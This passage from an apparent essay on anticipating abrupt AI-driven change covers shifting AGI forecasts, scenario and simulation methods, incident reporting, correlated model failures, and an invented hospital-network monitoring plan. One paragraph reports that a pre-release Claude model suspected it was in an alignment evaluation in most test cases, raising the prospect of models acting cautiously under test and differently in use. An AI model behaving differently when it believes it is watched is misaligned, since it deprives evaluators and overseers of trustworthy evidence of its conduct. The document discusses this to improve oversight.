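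Forecasts of AI itself have changed sharply. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, moved its dates earlier. All the forecasters in the update now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow its development. Previously, even the one who expected it soonest had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their main reason is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research. Another group, Sentinel, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW's *'I was seriously wrong'*.

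Earlier forecasts had moved in the same direction. In 2020, the median forecast among Metaculus users was that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most kinds of work as well as people, would arrive in about 2070. By early 2026, the median was about 2033. AI researchers' median date for machines outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey.

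A good forecaster may make a large revision in response to surprising news, but nobody should be able to predict the direction of the next revision. If you expect that next year you will give an event an 80% chance, you already have reason to give it about 80% today. A long run of revisions towards earlier dates therefore suggests that forecasters were too slow to learn from the evidence. Each year without AGI should even have moved forecasts slightly later, because it ruled out some early dates.

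Even if earlier forecasts placed AGI too late, the newest ones may not. Forecasters read the same news and one another's work, so several groups may be making the same mistake. Metaculus also uses a narrower definition of AGI than many experts do. Older studies, using limited data, found that people tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead no matter when they were asked. Estimates of how much AI speeds up research, including METR's, are uncertain.

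A few forecasts can already be compared with events. In a 2025 survey, a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set in mathematics, by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30%. AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems, in November 2026. One result can't show that 30% was unreasonable, but it came 14 years before the deadline. The AI Futures Project's prediction for 2027 can soon be checked in a similar way.

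These forecast dates are too unstable to plan around. They also concern what AI will be able to do, so they are a poor guide to when a hospital or a tax office will depend on it. Planners can instead compare the early end of the range with the time they need to prepare. If a hospital needs three years to train enough pharmacists to work without software, and there is a one-in-five chance that it will depend on that software within two years, it should start training them before forecasters agree on a date.

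### Scenarios and simulations

Military planners prepare for wars they consider unlikely if the consequences would be serious enough, and Sarma and colleagues recommend treating AI the same way. Scenario exercises help reveal which assumptions a decision depends on. In exercises in 2024, participants' recommendations varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. An official who took part would have learned that those two questions had to be answered before choosing a policy.

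A scenario can also draw attention to a risk that nobody has experienced. Darius and colleagues followed their electricity scenario with one about social welfare, in which interacting AI agents could end up implicitly scoring citizens. Such scenarios do not show how likely an outcome is, and detail can make them seem more likely than they are. If a scenario has five steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the last, the whole sequence has only about a 33% chance of happening. The flash economy in Critch's story needed more than five steps, and several of them were much less likely than 80%.

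Agent-based simulations replace the storyteller with programs that follow rules or AI models. Researchers can run the same crisis hundreds of times and change one condition at a time, as the simulations of financial markets did. The result depends on rules that the researchers choose. In the market that Ross and colleagues built, the price moves each round by the average net order multiplied by a constant. A larger constant represents a market with fewer willing buyers and sellers, where the same sell orders cause a bigger fall. Such a simulation is therefore better for comparing safeguards than for predicting the size of a crash.

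A useful check would be to fit a simulation to one event and see whether it reproduces another. For example, a simulated market could be fitted to the Flash Crash of 2010 and then tested on the market's reaction to the false report about the White House in 2013. Even a simulation that passed could miss behaviour that its rules leave out. A simulation of isolated agents would probably not have included a message board before OpenAI's agents improvised one.

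### What incident reports should contain

Reports of real failures avoid this problem, because they can include things that nobody imagined. They are most useful if researchers can do more than count the failures. Dobson and Carreras used little more than the time of each outage to estimate how power failures spread. If organisations reported the times of their AI agents' failures as accurately, researchers could begin to estimate *m*, the number of further failures per failure, for delegated systems too. The clocks used to record these times would have to be synchronised, which many were not in the Iberian blackout.

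Reports also need to include the number of decisions the systems made, because ten failures in a thousand decisions is a much higher rate than ten in a billion. Even a record without failures can't show that the failure rate is zero. If each decision fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of *n* decisions without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 3,000 decisions without a serious failure, a hospital can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about one in a thousand. It can be less confident if one flaw could affect many decisions at once. Fewer reports may not mean that the problem is fixed, because repairs can remove the symptoms and leave the cause, as they do in Christiano's story.

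Companies have reasons to keep such figures private, since a company that publishes alone may help its competitors or attract regulators. Sarma and colleagues discuss this problem for data on how far AI companies have automated their own research, the data they consider most relevant to sudden gains in capability. They suggest common standards and agreements to share the information, possibly with the government's help. Hospitals and banks would probably be reluctant too, so voluntary reports are likely to leave out the most embarrassing failures.

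### Measuring whether AI systems fail alike

Incident reports reveal a weakness shared by many systems only after it has caused harm. Ross and colleagues' method for comparing trading models could help find such weaknesses earlier in other fields, though they leave open whether other fields would give similar results. A regulator would give each model the same cases, remove the part of each answer that the relevant facts explain, and compare what remains across the models.

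Testing whether AI systems make errors on the same cases would show how much protection a second system offers. Suppose two AI systems sort hospital patients by urgency, and each misses 5% of the urgent ones. If their errors are independent, both miss the same patient in 0.25% of urgent cases. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the figure is 2.6%, more than ten times as high. Testing each system separately would not reveal the difference, because each would still miss 5% of urgent patients.

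Such tests are informative only if a model behaves the same way when people use it, which is becoming harder to check. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, in 96% of cases in a British government test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model that suspects a test may not change its behaviour, but if it suspects one in most cases, testers have few cases that show what it does when it suspects nothing. Comparisons between models could mislead for the same reason, because two models might both act cautiously in a test but differ in use, or the reverse.

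Records of AI systems' ordinary work could help people anticipate abrupt change. A regulator could compare how two models handled similar real patients, or a hospital could place test cases among its normal ones. These records would include fewer extreme situations than a designed test, so both are needed.

### An illustration: monitoring a hospital network

The following plan is an illustration, with an invented network and invented numbers. Eight hospitals use AI agents to order medicines, assign beds and schedule staff. The agents do this well. The danger is that many of them could fail together after the staff have forgotten how to do the work themselves. For each task, the network records:

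- **Authority delegated.** The share of decisions in which the agent only suggests, acts unless somebody objects, or acts alone.
- **Shared suppliers.** The company, model and data services on which each agent depends, including those its supplier buys from others.
- **Time to restore manual operation.** How long staff take to do the task at normal volume after somebody switches off the agent without notice.
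- **Safe waiting time.** How long the hospital can go without the task before patients come to harm.
- **Incidents.** Failures and near misses, with accurate times and the total number of decisions.

The most important figure is the time to restore manual operation divided by the safe waiting time. If it is above 1, patients come to harm before the staff can take over, so a failure would be abrupt for that hospital. The wards of one hospital keep enough medicine for 12 hours, and its drills give these results:

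| Drill | Time to restore manual ordering | Share of safe waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| January | 3 hours | 0.25 |
| July | 5 hours | 0.42 |
| The following January | 7 hours | 0.58 |

During this year the agent makes fewer mistakes than the pharmacists used to, and no serious incident occurs, so the hospital would look safer on ordinary performance figures. But the drills show that two experienced pharmacists have left and that their replacements have never placed a large order by hand.

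The network has agreed in advance what happens at each threshold:

| Trigger | Action | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring manual work takes more than half the safe waiting time | The agent gets no further authority, and more staff practise the task until a drill brings the figure down | Head of the department, within a week |
| It takes longer than the safe waiting time | The agent may only suggest, and a person approves each order | Medical director, within a day |
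| One supplier serves the same task in more than four of the eight hospitals | Hospitals install its updates at least a week apart and keep a backup from another supplier | The network's head of technology |
| Agents for the same task fail in two hospitals within an hour | Agents in the other hospitals stop acting alone | Software outside the agents, followed by a call to the duty manager |

The threshold is set at one half because a real failure could be worse than a drill, for example on a winter night with several nurses off sick. The response is designed to take little effort because most of these alarms will be false. Only the last trigger works automatically, because a fault in a shared model could reach all eight hospitals before a manager read the first report.

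That automatic rule could also cause problems. If six hospitals returned to manual ordering in the same minute and all phoned one medicine wholesaler, they would repeat what the data centres did to the grid in Virginia. The network should switch them over one at a time where stocks allow, and test beforehand how many calls the wholesaler can handle.

Drill results can also mislead if departments prepare for the drill itself. A department that knows the date can bring in its best people and do better than it normally would, so the network varies the hour and the ward. To protect patients, it tests one ward at a time and keeps the agent ready to resume. Two hospitals continue to order by hand for the first year as a comparison, like the lake that the researchers left unfertilised. Managers can then tell whether a slower drill reflects dependence on the agent or a bad influenza season. The network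 records every alarm, including those after which nothing happened, so that after a few years it can work out which thresholds were useful.

Managers of one hospital network cannot see who else depends on their suppliers. A company that serves only two of the network's eight hospitals might also serve the ambulance service, the wholesaler and the neighbouring hospitals that would take patients in an emergency. The regional health authority would have to combine the supplier lists and, once a year, run a drill in which all the organisations that share a supplier lose it on the same morning.
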